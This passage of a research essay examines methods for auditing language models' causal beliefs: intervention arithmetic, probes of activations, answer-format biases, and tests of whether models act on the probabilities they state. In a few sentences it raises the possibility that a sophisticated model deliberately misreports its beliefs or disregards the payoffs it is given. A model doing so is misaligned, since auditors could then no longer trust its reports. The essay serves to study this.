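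P(weight loss | do(diet)) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

If the model also answers that 70% of dieters exercise, then

P(weight loss | diet) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

The two sums differ only in their weights, because the share of exercisers is 40% in the whole town but 70% among dieters.

The auditor then asks directly what share of the town would lose weight if everyone went on the diet, and what share of the people now on the diet lose weight. A model that answers 0.71 to both has confused observing people who diet with putting everyone on the diet. The auditor also needs to elicit the 40% and the 70%, because a model that believed dieters exercise no more than anyone else would be right to give the same answer to both questions.

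The model's estimate of how many people exercise may be uncertain, so the auditor can ask for a range. With the other answers fixed, the probability under do(diet) is 0.5 + 0.3 × the share who exercise. If that share is between 30% and 50%, the probability is between 0.59 and 0.65, so uncertainty about exercise can't explain an answer of 0.71. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a model's own numbers, though a medical study described later tests a related averaging rule.

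### Did the diet make the difference?

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that a person would lose weight on the good diet but not on the bad one. In the original invented town, 65% would lose weight on the good diet and 35% on the bad one, so the average effect is 30 percentage points. The PNS is also 30%, but only if the good diet never stops anyone from losing weight, an assumption called monotonicity. If it stops 10 people in every hundred, the PNS is 40%. Without the assumption, the town's figures only narrow the PNS to between 30% and 65%, since the good diet can't help more people than would lose weight on it.

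The related probability of necessity is the chance that someone like Ana, who ate well and lost weight, would not have lost weight on the bad diet. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) notes that in general we can determine only a range for this probability. Under monotonicity, we can calculate it exactly. Half of the town lost weight, but only 35% would have if everyone had eaten badly, so 15% of the town lost weight because of the good diet. Since 37% of the town ate well and lost weight, the probability for Ana is 15/37, or about 41%. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the good diet would have worked for someone who ate badly and didn't lose weight.

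A researcher can ask a model for such a probability or compute it from many yes-or-no answers about individual cases. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) found that direct questions made three models look more capable than they were. Averaging over cases can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If it wrongly says that the diet made the difference for Ana and that it didn't for Ben, the two errors cancel in the average. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) therefore scores necessity and sufficiency case by case.

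### The whole path and its parts

In the original town, exercise raises the share of people who eat well by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, and eating well raises the share who lose weight by 30 points. Exercise causes weight loss through diet only in people who eat well because they exercise and lose weight because they eat well. Under monotonicity, and with no hidden common cause, that is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of people. Exercise also has a direct effect of 30 points on weight loss, so its total effect is 18 + 30 = 48 points. A model that gives 60, 30 and 30 for the separate arrows should give 48 for the total.

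Both rules hold only under certain conditions. Adding the direct and indirect effects works here because exercise adds the same 30 points on either diet. The multiplication could fail if exercise made some people eat worse and some of them lost weight because they ate worse. Exercise would then have caused their weight loss too, so 18% would be too low.

Maasch and colleagues prove that under monotonicity the PNS multiplies in this way wherever every path from the cause to the effect passes through the same intermediate variable. They tested models on it with a story about eight people at a party. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven candies, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least seven, and so on up to Yasmin. All of Xinyu's influence on Yasmin passes through Celine and then Daphne, so

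PNS(Xinyu → Yasmin) = PNS(Xinyu → Celine) × PNS(Celine → Daphne) × PNS(Daphne → Yasmin).

For each pair of people, the researchers drew 1,000 random distributions of candy. The model answered yes-or-no questions about who would be happy, both under the distribution as given and assuming that someone else was happy regardless of the candy. The researchers then computed the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) from the answers, so the model never had to state a probability.

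They counted an estimate as valid if it was within 10% of the true value, and two estimates that should be equal as consistent if they were within 10% of each other. A model passed either test if at least 90% of its estimates did. A model that doubled both the PNS for the whole path and every product of the path's parts would be consistent but invalid.

OpenAI's o1 was the only one of seven models that was both valid and consistent. GPT-4o came closest of the others when the prompt included two worked examples. On average, more than 77% of its estimates for parts of the path and more than 95% of the products were valid, but none of its estimates for the whole path were. In some answers, it followed the chain of people only partway. An auditor who asked only about the parts would have missed this failure. The remaining models were neither valid nor consistent, and their errors grew as more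 people stood between cause and effect.

The experiment used one toy problem and no model more recent than o1. The prompt supplied the rules of the party, so the experiment tested reasoning rather than stored beliefs. But the consistency test doesn't require knowing the true values, so an auditor could apply it to a model's own numbers about exercise, diet and weight loss.

### Belief or invention?

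A model will give a number for almost anything, so a number alone is no evidence of a belief. Nafar and colleagues randomly swapped the variable names in their questions, which produced questions such as how likely "construction time" is to be true given lung cancer. The models still gave numbers, which were only slightly better than random ones. Even for the real questions, the researchers told the model to give its best guess and warned that it would have to estimate a lot.

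The real questions did get more informative answers. Every model without extended reasoning came closer to the published probabilities than a baseline that gave all outcomes equal probability. Treating GPT-4o's probabilities as extra observations also helped when only ten data points were available, raising the average score on nine classification tasks from 0.63 to 0.70 with one type of graph. Memorization may explain some of this, since the 80 networks are public, but the answers clearly depended on what the questions were about.

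The number a model states also differs from the probability that it will write a particular word next. When Nafar and colleagues used the model's next-word probability for an outcome's name, such as "True", as the estimate, the results were worse than random.

A model that works out a number on the spot can still be reporting a belief, as long as the number depends on something stable. Someone asked how many windows their house has will probably count them from memory, and the answer is still what they believe.

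Repeated sampling can partly show whether a model has a settled number for an effect. A wide spread suggests that it doesn't, though the average may still be stable. A narrow spread doesn't show that the number is accurate. Llama 3.1 8B gave practically the same coefficients in nearly all its runs and was often the least accurate model. GPT-5.4's answers shifted between batches, which suggests that 25 runs in a row can understate the spread. It is better to spread the repeats over time and to vary the units and wording. Nafar and colleagues found that changes to the prompt didn't affect their overall results, but an average over 80 networks can hide large changes in individual numbers.

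An auditor can also ask for a range and compare it with the model's repeated answers. If a model gives a range of 25 to 35 points for the effect of diet, but its answers to repeated questions run from 5 to 60, the range is no more trustworthy than any of the single numbers. Yamaoka and colleagues asked for a measure of spread with each equation but didn't analyse it, and they leave the reliability of models' stated uncertainty to future work. If only the sign of the effect stays the same across repeats and rewordings, the auditor can report that the model believes the diet helps, but not that it believes the diet adds 30 points.

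## Can the answer format hide what the model represents?

The checks so far assume that a model's written answers reflect its beliefs, but a "no" to "does diet affect weight loss?" may come from how the model handles yes-or-no questions rather than from what it believes about diet. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that phrasing questions as yes-or-no significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. If a model's activations represented one answer but the model gave another, an audit based on its replies could record the wrong belief.

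The main evidence for such a mismatch in causal questions comes from Ding and Zhang's fictional-world experiment. They conclude that the model encodes the right causal direction but can't express it in a Yes or No answer, and they call this Causal Tongue-Tie. The experiment uses the main tools for comparing answers with activations, but its results support a narrower conclusion than theirs.

### A probe trained on common sense

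The questions come from CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 causal problems. Each problem has a causal graph and a question about it, which a template puts into words. A program computes the right answer (*RE-IMAGINE*, 2025). *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder tests formal reasoning from stated premises, since the prompt contains all the necessary information.

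In CLadder's commonsense problems, the prompt agrees with everyday knowledge. In its anti-commonsense problems, the prompt contradicts it, as in the world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Ding and Zhang recorded each model's activation at the end of the prompt, when the model had processed the problem but not yet begun to answer. They then compared two readings of the same pass. One was the model's own answer, meaning whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability. The other came from a linear probe, which computes

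probability of a label = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Ding and Zhang fitted w and b to the commonsense problems, froze them, and applied the probe to 80 anti-commonsense problems. If the probe had learned only which causes usually lead to which effects, it should do badly on those problems.

The tests covered nine models, including seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time on every model, while the Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. Larger models did not close the gap. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 100% of the time and the Yes/No answers 50%.

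Several controls suggest that the probe's success was not an accident of the method:

- Ding and Zhang gave each pair of events a random label and trained new probes on these labels. The new probes scored 64% to 69%. They probably beat 50% because 13 of the 31 types of cause-effect pair appeared in both training and test problems.
- Readings along random directions in the activations scored 55% to 66%.
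- The choice of layer mattered little. At layers 8 and 16, fixed in advance, the probe still scored at least 91.9%.
- On five wordings of the questions, including a passive and a Chinese one, newly trained probes scored at least 96.3%, and the Yes/No answers between 52.5% and 71.3%.

### What did the probe learn to read?

The probe and the model seem to have had different tasks. The appendix describes two versions of each problem, one asking whether the cause produces the effect and one asking the reverse, and the probe learned to tell them apart. Several models' probes scored 99.4%, which matches 159 out of 160 but is impossible on 80 prompts. The Yes/No score covers 80 prompts, and "Yes" was correct for 47.5% of them. If these prompts had all asked whether the cause produces the effect, "Yes" would always have been correct. They were apparently CLadder's original questions, which can require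 calculations with probabilities. A model could easily represent which event was the cause and still get the calculation wrong.

Qwen2.5-7B's Yes/No answers were right on 53.7% of the commonsense problems and 50.0% of the anti-commonsense ones. Two of the nine models answered "Yes" to every anti-commonsense problem. These models seem to have been unable to do the task in one step, or to have strongly preferred one word. Ding and Zhang argue instead that the models' stated answers revert to common sense, but then the models should be right on nearly all the commonsense problems and wrong on nearly all the others.

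The probe may also have relied on word order. If a story mentions the cause first, a probe can separate the two versions of a question by detecting whether the question keeps the story's order. The random-label control can't rule this out, because it gave both versions the same label. Word order is probably not the whole explanation, because a probe trained on the original wording scored 83.8% on the passive wording, which would normally reverse the order of the events.

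Other transfers were much worse. A probe trained on the passive wording scored 50.0% on the original, and the average across all such transfers was 67.2%. Ding and Zhang also applied the CLadder probe to CounterBench, a benchmark with invented words. It scored 84.4% and 91.3% on two sets of problems at layer 24, but only 50.6% and 60.6% at layer 16, and they chose layer 24 after seeing the results. The probe's output therefore depends heavily on the wording and the layer, so there is little basis for treating it as the model's belief.

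Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the direction label is partly confounded with question format. They rely instead on a second experiment, with stories that distinguish direct causation from a common cause and from mere co-occurrence. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own Yes/No answers were both right on all of these stories, 24 out of 24 for each of six kinds. These better-controlled stories are evidence that the activations track direct causation, but they show no gap between the activations and the answers. When Ding and Zhang left two kinds of story out of the probe's training, the probe got only 2 of 24 right on one of them, while the model still answered every question of that kind correctly.

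Another useful control would be to delete the story from the prompt and test whether the probe still works. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) did this with logic problems, where a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one. Deleting the premises lowered the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.82, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. In CLadder, a probe could similarly infer the direction from the general fact that smoking affects cancer, regardless of the story.

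### Does the model use what the probe finds?

One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Ding and Zhang tried three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, all at its last layer (27).

In the first, they subtracted the activation for each reversed commonsense question from the activation for its forward version, found the direction along which these differences were largest, and erased it from the activations for 30 pairs of questions. Before the erasure, the two versions of a question led to somewhat different probabilities for the next word. Erasing the direction reduced this difference, measured as KL divergence, by 96.3%. Erasing a random direction changed almost nothing, and erasing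 a direction derived from nonsense stories reduced the difference by 31.7%.

The model's output therefore depends on something in that direction. But Ding and Zhang chose the direction because the paired activations differed most along it, so removing it just before the output was likely to make the outputs similar. LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to read the label, provides a more informative comparison. It reduced the difference by only 21.6%, but it should have removed most of it if the model's output depended mainly on what the probe reads.

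The second intervention shifted the activation only along the same direction. Even the largest shift raised the share of "Yes" answers to the anti-commonsense problems only from 67.5% to 71.3%, and accuracy changed by about one point. Ding and Zhang treat this as inconclusive because 80 problems are too few to detect an accuracy change smaller than about ten points. The result is not evidence that the direction controls the answer.

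The third intervention was activation patching, which replaces a whole activation with one from another prompt. Ding and Zhang took 42 anti-commonsense problems the model had got wrong. In each, they replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with one from a commonsense problem the model had got right, usually with the same type of causal graph. This corrected 24 of the 42 answers, or 57%. Activations from other problems chosen at random corrected 13, and adding only the average difference between the two sets of activations corrected 8.

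The 57% mostly shows how often the donor problem's answer happened to be right, so it is weak evidence that the model can use the hidden information once something releases it. After the last layer, the model only converts the activation into word probabilities, so replacing the whole activation there with the donor's makes the model give the donor's answer. If the model wrongly answered "Yes" and the donor's answer was "No", the patch corrects the error whatever the original activation contained. Patching at an earlier layer would be a better test, because the model would still have to combine the new activation with the story.

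### Five ways to ask about an arrow

The strongest evidence that format matters comes from a simpler experiment, in which Ding and Zhang kept the stories the same and changed only how the model had to answer. They tried five formats. The table shows four of them, with the questions adapted to the smoking example.

| Answer format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| "Did smoking cause lung cancer?" (Yes or No) | 26.3% | 68.8% |
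| The same question about a "real" cause | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| A question in arrow notation | 71.3% | 97.5% |
| A choice between smoking → cancer and cancer → smoking | 98.8% | 100% |

These differences are large, but the question in the last format is easier. It presupposes that one of the two arrows exists, so the model only has to choose a direction. The Yes/No question also requires it to decide whether there is an effect at all. The four formats in which Qwen2.5-7B scored below 40% included lettered options worded as "Yes, c causes e" and "No, c does not cause e". So lettered options alone don't explain the high score in the last format, and the model did much better when "no effect" was not an option.

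A forced choice between the two directions of an arrow is therefore unsuitable for eliciting a whole graph. It would produce an arrow between ice cream sales and drownings, though neither causes the other, and ten variables would always yield 45 arrows, one for each pair. It can settle the direction of an effect only after another question has established that there is one.

The forced choice may not require the model to override common sense. In a story where smoking prevents lung cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, because smoking changes the risk. A model that ignored the story would choose the same arrow.

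The "wrong" Yes/No answers may also be defensible. The answer key in this comparison counts "Yes" as correct for every item, but if smoking prevents lung cancer, most English speakers would answer "no" to "did smoking cause lung cancer?" A question about a direct effect avoids this ambiguity, and the 72-billion-parameter model got 96.3% right in that format. The word "real" may also lead the models to answer about the actual world. When Ding and Zhang restated the model's own correct choice of arrow as a sentence and then asked about a real cause, the two models they tested answered "Yes" only 11% and 20% of the time. We would expect such low rates if the models interpreted the question as being about something other than the arrow.

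Another weakness is that the correct arrow was apparently always option A, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Qwen2.5-7B usually chose B when the options were worded as yes and no, so it didn't simply prefer A, but the experiment should still have swapped the options.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) shows how to separate such influences. A "yes" combines a verdict on the claim, a preference for the word itself, and often a preference for the first option. The study varied these independently in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models and found widespread biases that differed between models. It used moral dilemmas, but the same method can be applied to causal claims. An auditor could ask whether diet affects weight loss and whether diet has no effect on weight loss, each with the options in both orders. A model with a stable belief should answer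 "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, regardless of which option comes first.

Repeating the Yes/No question wouldn't reveal the problem, because Qwen2.5-7B was confident in most of its answers, even though most were wrong according to the answer key. It gave more than 97% of the probability to one of the two words on 41% of the items, and was close to undecided on only 16%.

### The right answer behind the wrong threshold

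Recovering an answer that is missing from the reply may not require activations. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid. It answered "Yes" every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, which looks like hidden knowledge.

But the model's own scores contained most of the same information. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score for "No" from the score for "Yes", and this margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The margin tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero even for invalid ones, so the model always answered "Yes". Using a threshold fitted to other problems instead of zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models,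 the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01.

The same problem may explain part of Causal Tongue-Tie. When Ding and Zhang tried to recalibrate Qwen2.5-7B's Yes/No scores, a threshold of about −6.15 separated the calibration questions perfectly, even though the model answered "No" to almost all of them. At that threshold, "No" is nearly 500 times as likely as "Yes". Ding and Zhang dismiss the new threshold as an artefact, and it may reflect the same wording cues as the probe. But we would also expect this result if the right answer had reached the output and the original threshold were in the wrong place. Reporting the AUC of the Yes/No margin would test this directly.

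Comparing different measures can also exaggerate the gap between what a model represents and what it answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B distinguished hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The study calls this a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But AUC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones across all thresholds, while the second figure is the share of hazards the model flagged at a single threshold. A high threshold for flagging hazards could account for some of the difference.

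Adjusting the threshold does not always work. Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters 49 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contained the same evidence word for word but asked different causal questions. For example, suppose two groups of schools had similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one adopted a new programme. This supports using the other group as a comparison for sixth-grade results, but not for ninth-grade results. A pair counted as correct only if the model labelled both prompts correctly, so recognising that the evidence sounded favourable was not enough.

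Probes recovered 18 to 21 of the 49 pairs. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe recovered 21, the model's highest-scoring options recovered 4, and a classifier trained on its scores for the four options recovered 8. The probe recovered none when the evidence was deleted. These results are better evidence than Ding and Zhang's that activations can contain causal information missing from the answer scores. But the probes failed on more than half of the pairs, and Kong and Li do not claim that the model uses the information when it answers.

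### Would the result hold for stored beliefs?

In all these causal experiments, the prompt supplied the evidence, so the results apply to claims in the prompt, not stored beliefs. *Inside-Out* (2025) provides the nearest evidence on stored knowledge, using factual questions. On average across three models, a classifier reading the activations found 40% more knowledge than methods based on word probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Stored causal beliefs might show a similar gap, but this would have to be measured.

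It is hard to check whether a method has correctly identified a model's stored beliefs, because there is no independent record of them. One solution is to train a known belief into a model, as Slocum and colleagues did with false facts. They then applied a probe trained to separate true from false statements on general-knowledge questions. The probe mostly classified the trained-in falsehoods as true, except the most blatant ones. But it did the same for falsehoods that appeared only in the prompt, so a "true" classification doesn't show that the model has stored a belief.

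A stricter probe, trained to separate false claims from true ones across many subjects, detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claims, since the probe may have picked up the unusual style of the training documents. Yet Sutradhar and Roger found signs of falsity for false facts in a prompt using a different method, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. The models and prompts differed, but the contrast shows that two ways of reading activations can give opposite impressions of a claim in a prompt.

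A test of stored causal beliefs could combine these methods. For example, researchers would train a model on documents claiming that an invented food additive slows weight loss, then ask about the additive without any story in the prompt. They would train the probe on other pairs of events, including some with only a common cause and some with no connection, and vary which event the question mentions first. They would compare the probe with the Yes/No margin and with several answer formats. To test whether the model uses the information, they could erase it at an early layer and see whether the model's dietary advice changed.

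The researchers could also vary the prompt's content. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) compares prompts that repeat a causal link the model already knows, add a new one, contradict a known one, or mention something irrelevant. A probe that detects stored beliefs should give the same reading in all four cases, while one that follows the prompt would change its reading when the prompt contradicts the stored link.

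Nobody seems to have run such a test on stored causal beliefs, or to have repeated Ding and Zhang's experiment on a current frontier model. Their largest model dates from 2024, and the newer Qwen3 models in the other probing studies had at most 8 billion parameters. Outsiders could run the experiment on larger models with published weights. If only the developer can access a model's activations, outsiders can still compare answer formats, and they can calculate the Yes/No margin if the developer provides word probabilities.

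## Does the model act on the beliefs it reports?

An auditor with no access to a model's activations can still compare what the model states with what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires a model to draw on a belief when it produces its output. Yamin and colleagues turned a version of this condition into a statistical test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a certain illness. They describe the same patient in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second, and ask the model to diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer. Only the researchers know whether the patient is ill.

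### Two conditions

The first condition is that the decision should carry no information about the illness that the stated probability lacks. If θ is the patient's true condition, p the stated probability and a the decision, then

P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p).

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses 40 of them as ill. If 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60, the model fails the test, because the patients it diagnosed were ill more often than the rest, although it gave them all the same probability. It fails even though it is well calibrated for the group as a whole, since 30 of the 100 patients are ill. If half the patients in each group were ill instead, the model would pass despite being badly calibrated.

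A model that stated random numbers and made random decisions would satisfy the first condition too. The second condition therefore requires choices to shift steadily as the stated probability rises. Let q_a(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes decision a, and let d_a be how much more that decision is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then the sum

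Σ q_a(p) × d_a, taken over the possible decisions,

must never fall as p rises. Suppose d is 0 for ruling the illness out, 0.4 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. If the model rules it out for 80% of the patients with the lowest stated probabilities, defers on 15% and diagnoses 5%, the sum is 0.11. If the shares for the next group are 50%, 30% and 20%, it rises to 0.32, as it should.

### Why the preferences can stay unknown

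The values of d depend on how heavily the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, which is unknown. A program therefore searches for values that make the sum rise steadily, and the model fails only if none exist.

The first condition doesn't depend on these values at all. Yamin and colleagues assume a roughly rational decision maker, whose choice probabilities q maximise

Σ q_a × v_a(p) − C(q).

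Here v_a(p) is the expected value of decision a, and C is a penalty for always choosing the same option. With this penalty, the model is more likely to choose better options but not certain to. The patient's details enter the formula only through p. If the model believes that two patients have the same probability, it therefore faces the same choice for both, whatever it prefers, and any difference between its decisions is due to chance. Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are also sufficient, meaning that if both hold, some roughly rational decision maker who sincerely held the stated probabilities could have produced the same data.

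The preferences can be anything, but they must be the same for every patient. Suppose a model diagnoses older patients more readily than younger ones at the same probability of illness, because it thinks a missed diagnosis is worse for them. If older patients are also ill more often than their stated probabilities imply, the model will fail the first test even though it reported its beliefs sincerely. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that data on choices cannot distinguish such a preference from a hidden belief, and count both as belief.

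### Results on four diagnoses

The study used real patient data for structural heart disease and diabetes, and probability models built by a paediatric expert for fever and colic in children. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on 200 cases per diagnosis with five repetitions.

All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed the first test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared prediction error. It also shows the margin on the second test, which is the smallest rise in the sum between neighbouring groups at the most favourable values of d.

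| Model | Reduction in error from adding the decision | Average margin on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

For the three stronger models, adding the decision reduced the error only slightly, except on heart disease, where it reduced the error by 10% to 22%. The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations, although all 16 had failed the formal test. Either the decisions sometimes carried too little extra information to improve prediction, or the formal test was too sensitive. Shuffling the decisions among patients with similar stated probabilities would show how often chance alone produces a failure.

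Random variation in the stated probabilities could also explain part of the gap. When the researchers repeated the same question, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If each answer is a noisy reading of a steady belief, the decision is a second reading of that belief and adds some information about the patient, even if the model is hiding nothing.

On the second test, 9 of the 16 combinations had a margin clearly above zero, 6 had intervals that included zero, and one, Llama on fever, was a violation. A positive margin is fairly weak evidence because the search for favourable values of d is flexible. With three decisions and five groups of patients, choices unrelated to the stated probability would produce a positive margin about one time in six. A model that diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability rose would also pass, since the program would find values of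 d that favour wrong diagnoses, so the fitted values are worth inspecting too.

The two tests can also give very different results for the same model. On colic, Llama had the largest margin in the study but also the largest failure of the first condition. Its choices closely followed its stated probabilities, but those probabilities left out much of what its decisions revealed.

### The right order on the wrong scale

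Passing both tests doesn't show that the stated numbers are the ones the model uses. Suppose a model always reports the square of its real belief, stating 81% when it believes 90% and 25% when it believes 50%. Ranking or grouping patients by these reports gives the same result as using the real beliefs, so the model passes. Yamin and colleagues note that the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model either.

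Stating the payoffs can reveal such a distortion. If missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to diagnose whenever the probability is above one third, so a model that states 25% and diagnoses anyway is not acting on its stated probability. Smolin and Wilder gave such instructions in three equivalent forms, as a probability threshold, as how much worse one kind of error is than the other, and as the odds of a bet. They fitted their single-belief model on two forms and predicted decisions under the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable language models but were much worse for weaker ones, whose decisions didn't fit a common scale.

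This approach relies on the model adopting the payoffs it is given. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another paper by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences. If a model's actions don't match its reported belief, it may therefore have either misreported the belief or ignored the stated payoffs.

### Numbers that match decisions but not each other

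Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities fit together. By the law of iterated expectation, the probability for a group must equal the average for its subgroups, weighted by their size:

P(θ | x) = Σ P(θ | x, z) × P(z | x), summed over the values of z.

Here x is the patient's description and z is a further detail, such as blood pressure. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of diabetes and a 50% chance of high blood pressure. It also puts the chance of diabetes at 50% if the patient has high blood pressure and 20% if not. Those last two numbers average to 35%, not 30%, so the four numbers can't all be right. Unlike the adjustment formula, this rule involves no intervention.

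The models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. The results can differ because the decision tests use only the 30%. A model can base every decision on that number even if it doesn't fit the other three, or it can report four numbers that fit perfectly but don't affect its decisions. An audit therefore has to test both whether the numbers are consistent and whether the model acts on them.

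### From diagnoses to interventions

All these results concern beliefs about diagnoses, not causes. Swollen ankles are a sign of heart disease, but bandaging them doesn't treat the heart. A model could pass every test above if it had learned only which symptoms accompany which illnesses, and had no beliefs about whether changing one would change the other.

In a causal version of the test, the model would choose interventions, and the auditor would compare its choices with its stated graph. It could work as follows:

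1. Elicit the graph and the strengths of its arrows with structured queries.
2. Calculate which of two interventions should achieve a goal better if the graph is right.
3. In a new conversation, state the goal, the payoffs and the costs, and have the model choose. Repeat with the options in both orders.

In the original invented town, people who eat well lose weight more often than those who don't, by 48 percentage points, and the gap is the same for exercise. But diet causes only 30 points of its gap, while exercise causes all 48. If a diet programme and an exercise programme cost the same, a model that acts on the graph should choose exercise, while a model that acts on associations would have no reason to prefer either, even if it had drawn the graph correctly.

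An auditor could apply both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions using many interventions that researchers have already tested in trials. First, once the model's stated effects are known, its choice should not help predict which intervention did better in the trial. Second, the model should choose an option more often when the advantage it states for that option is larger. Smolin and Wilder came closest to this test. They asked about social science experiments, and the decisions included which condition to prioritise for a follow-up. But they elicited no graph, and nobody seems to have run the full comparison on a language model.

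Systems that combine stated causal graphs with interventions don't necessarily test whether the model acts on its graph. In *AgentCBO* (2026), a language model judges which variables affect which, but a separate optimisation rule selects the interventions. Poor selections could reveal errors in the graph, but not whether the model would act on it.

### Recovering a graph from preferences

Choosing between two programmes tests their total effects, and many graphs could imply the same choice. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show how preferences over interventions can reveal individual causal judgements. Suppose Ben neither exercises nor eats well, and a model can either get him to exercise or get him to exercise and also put him on a good diet. If it places no value on the addition, it acts as if exercise alone would lead Ben to eat well. In symbols, the model is indifferent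 between

do(exercise) and do(exercise, good diet).

If the model assigned only an 80% chance to exercise improving Ben's diet, it would still place some value on the addition. Halpern and Piermont handle such uncertainty by conditioning each comparison on a full description of the situation, including the background factors that determine how Ben responds.

The model may also be indifferent because it doesn't care what Ben eats and thinks that diet has no effect on his weight. It would then be indifferent whether or not it believed that exercise changes his diet. Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences determine a single causal model, at least for the situations the decision maker considers possible, only when this ambiguity never arises. An auditor could reduce the ambiguity by attaching a separate payoff to every variable, so that Ben's diet mattered in itself.

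Their main theorem states that a decision maker's preferences fit some causal model, together with a probability for each situation and a value for each outcome, exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Roughly, these require that:

- the preferences combine consistently across situations;
- the decision maker has no doubt about how the variables respond to one another;
- every intervention leads to some definite value for each variable;
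- setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing;
- the implied effects form no cycle.

The causal model need not be true, which suits an audit of beliefs. Schenone's *Causality* (2018) gives a different set of axioms, equivalent to the existence of a unique acyclic graph that also captures the conditional independences in the decision maker's beliefs.

The full theory needs far more choices than an auditor can collect. With three yes-or-no variables, each can be left alone, set to yes or set to no, which gives 27 interventions and 351 pairs to compare. With ten variables there are 59,049 interventions, not counting conditional plans such as "if Ben exercises, change his diet". In practice, an auditor would have to select the comparisons for which the stated graph and its most likely alternatives predict different choices.

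### Recovering a graph from competence

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent performs well, rather than that its preferences are consistent. They prove that if an agent makes the best decision under a large enough set of known changes to its environment, the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its payoff can be worked out from its decisions. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To assess risk well there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

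The proof finds the points at which the agent's best decision switches. In a simplified example, a bettor is offered an even-money bet that a random resident of the invented town will lose weight. With probability r, everyone goes on the good diet. Otherwise, something prevents anyone from losing weight. Since 65% of the town would lose weight on the diet, the chance of winning is 0.65 × r, and a good bettor starts to accept the bet when r passes 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77. An observer can calculate the 65% from that switching point without asking for it. A bettor who confused the effect of the diet with the 74% of current dieters who lose weight would switch at about 0.68.

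Richens and Everitt's proof concerns agents that do well in the real environment. But an agent that always made the best decision according to a false causal model would reveal that model in the same way, so an auditor could also use switching points to study mistaken beliefs.

If an agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate. For small shortfalls from optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak arrows may be missing. The theorem also excludes rare, finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the outcomes but not the average payoff.

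### Do language models meet the assumptions?

| Assumption | Language models |
|---|---|
| The decision doesn't affect the environment (Richens and Everitt). | Bets and predictions meet it. Running a diet programme doesn't. |
| The agent does nearly as well as possible under every change to any variable, and observers know its payoffs (Richens and Everitt). | No study described here has established this, and models may not adopt the payoffs they are given. |
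| Preferences are consistent across all interventions (Halpern and Piermont). | Doubtful, since wording and option order can change a model's answers. |
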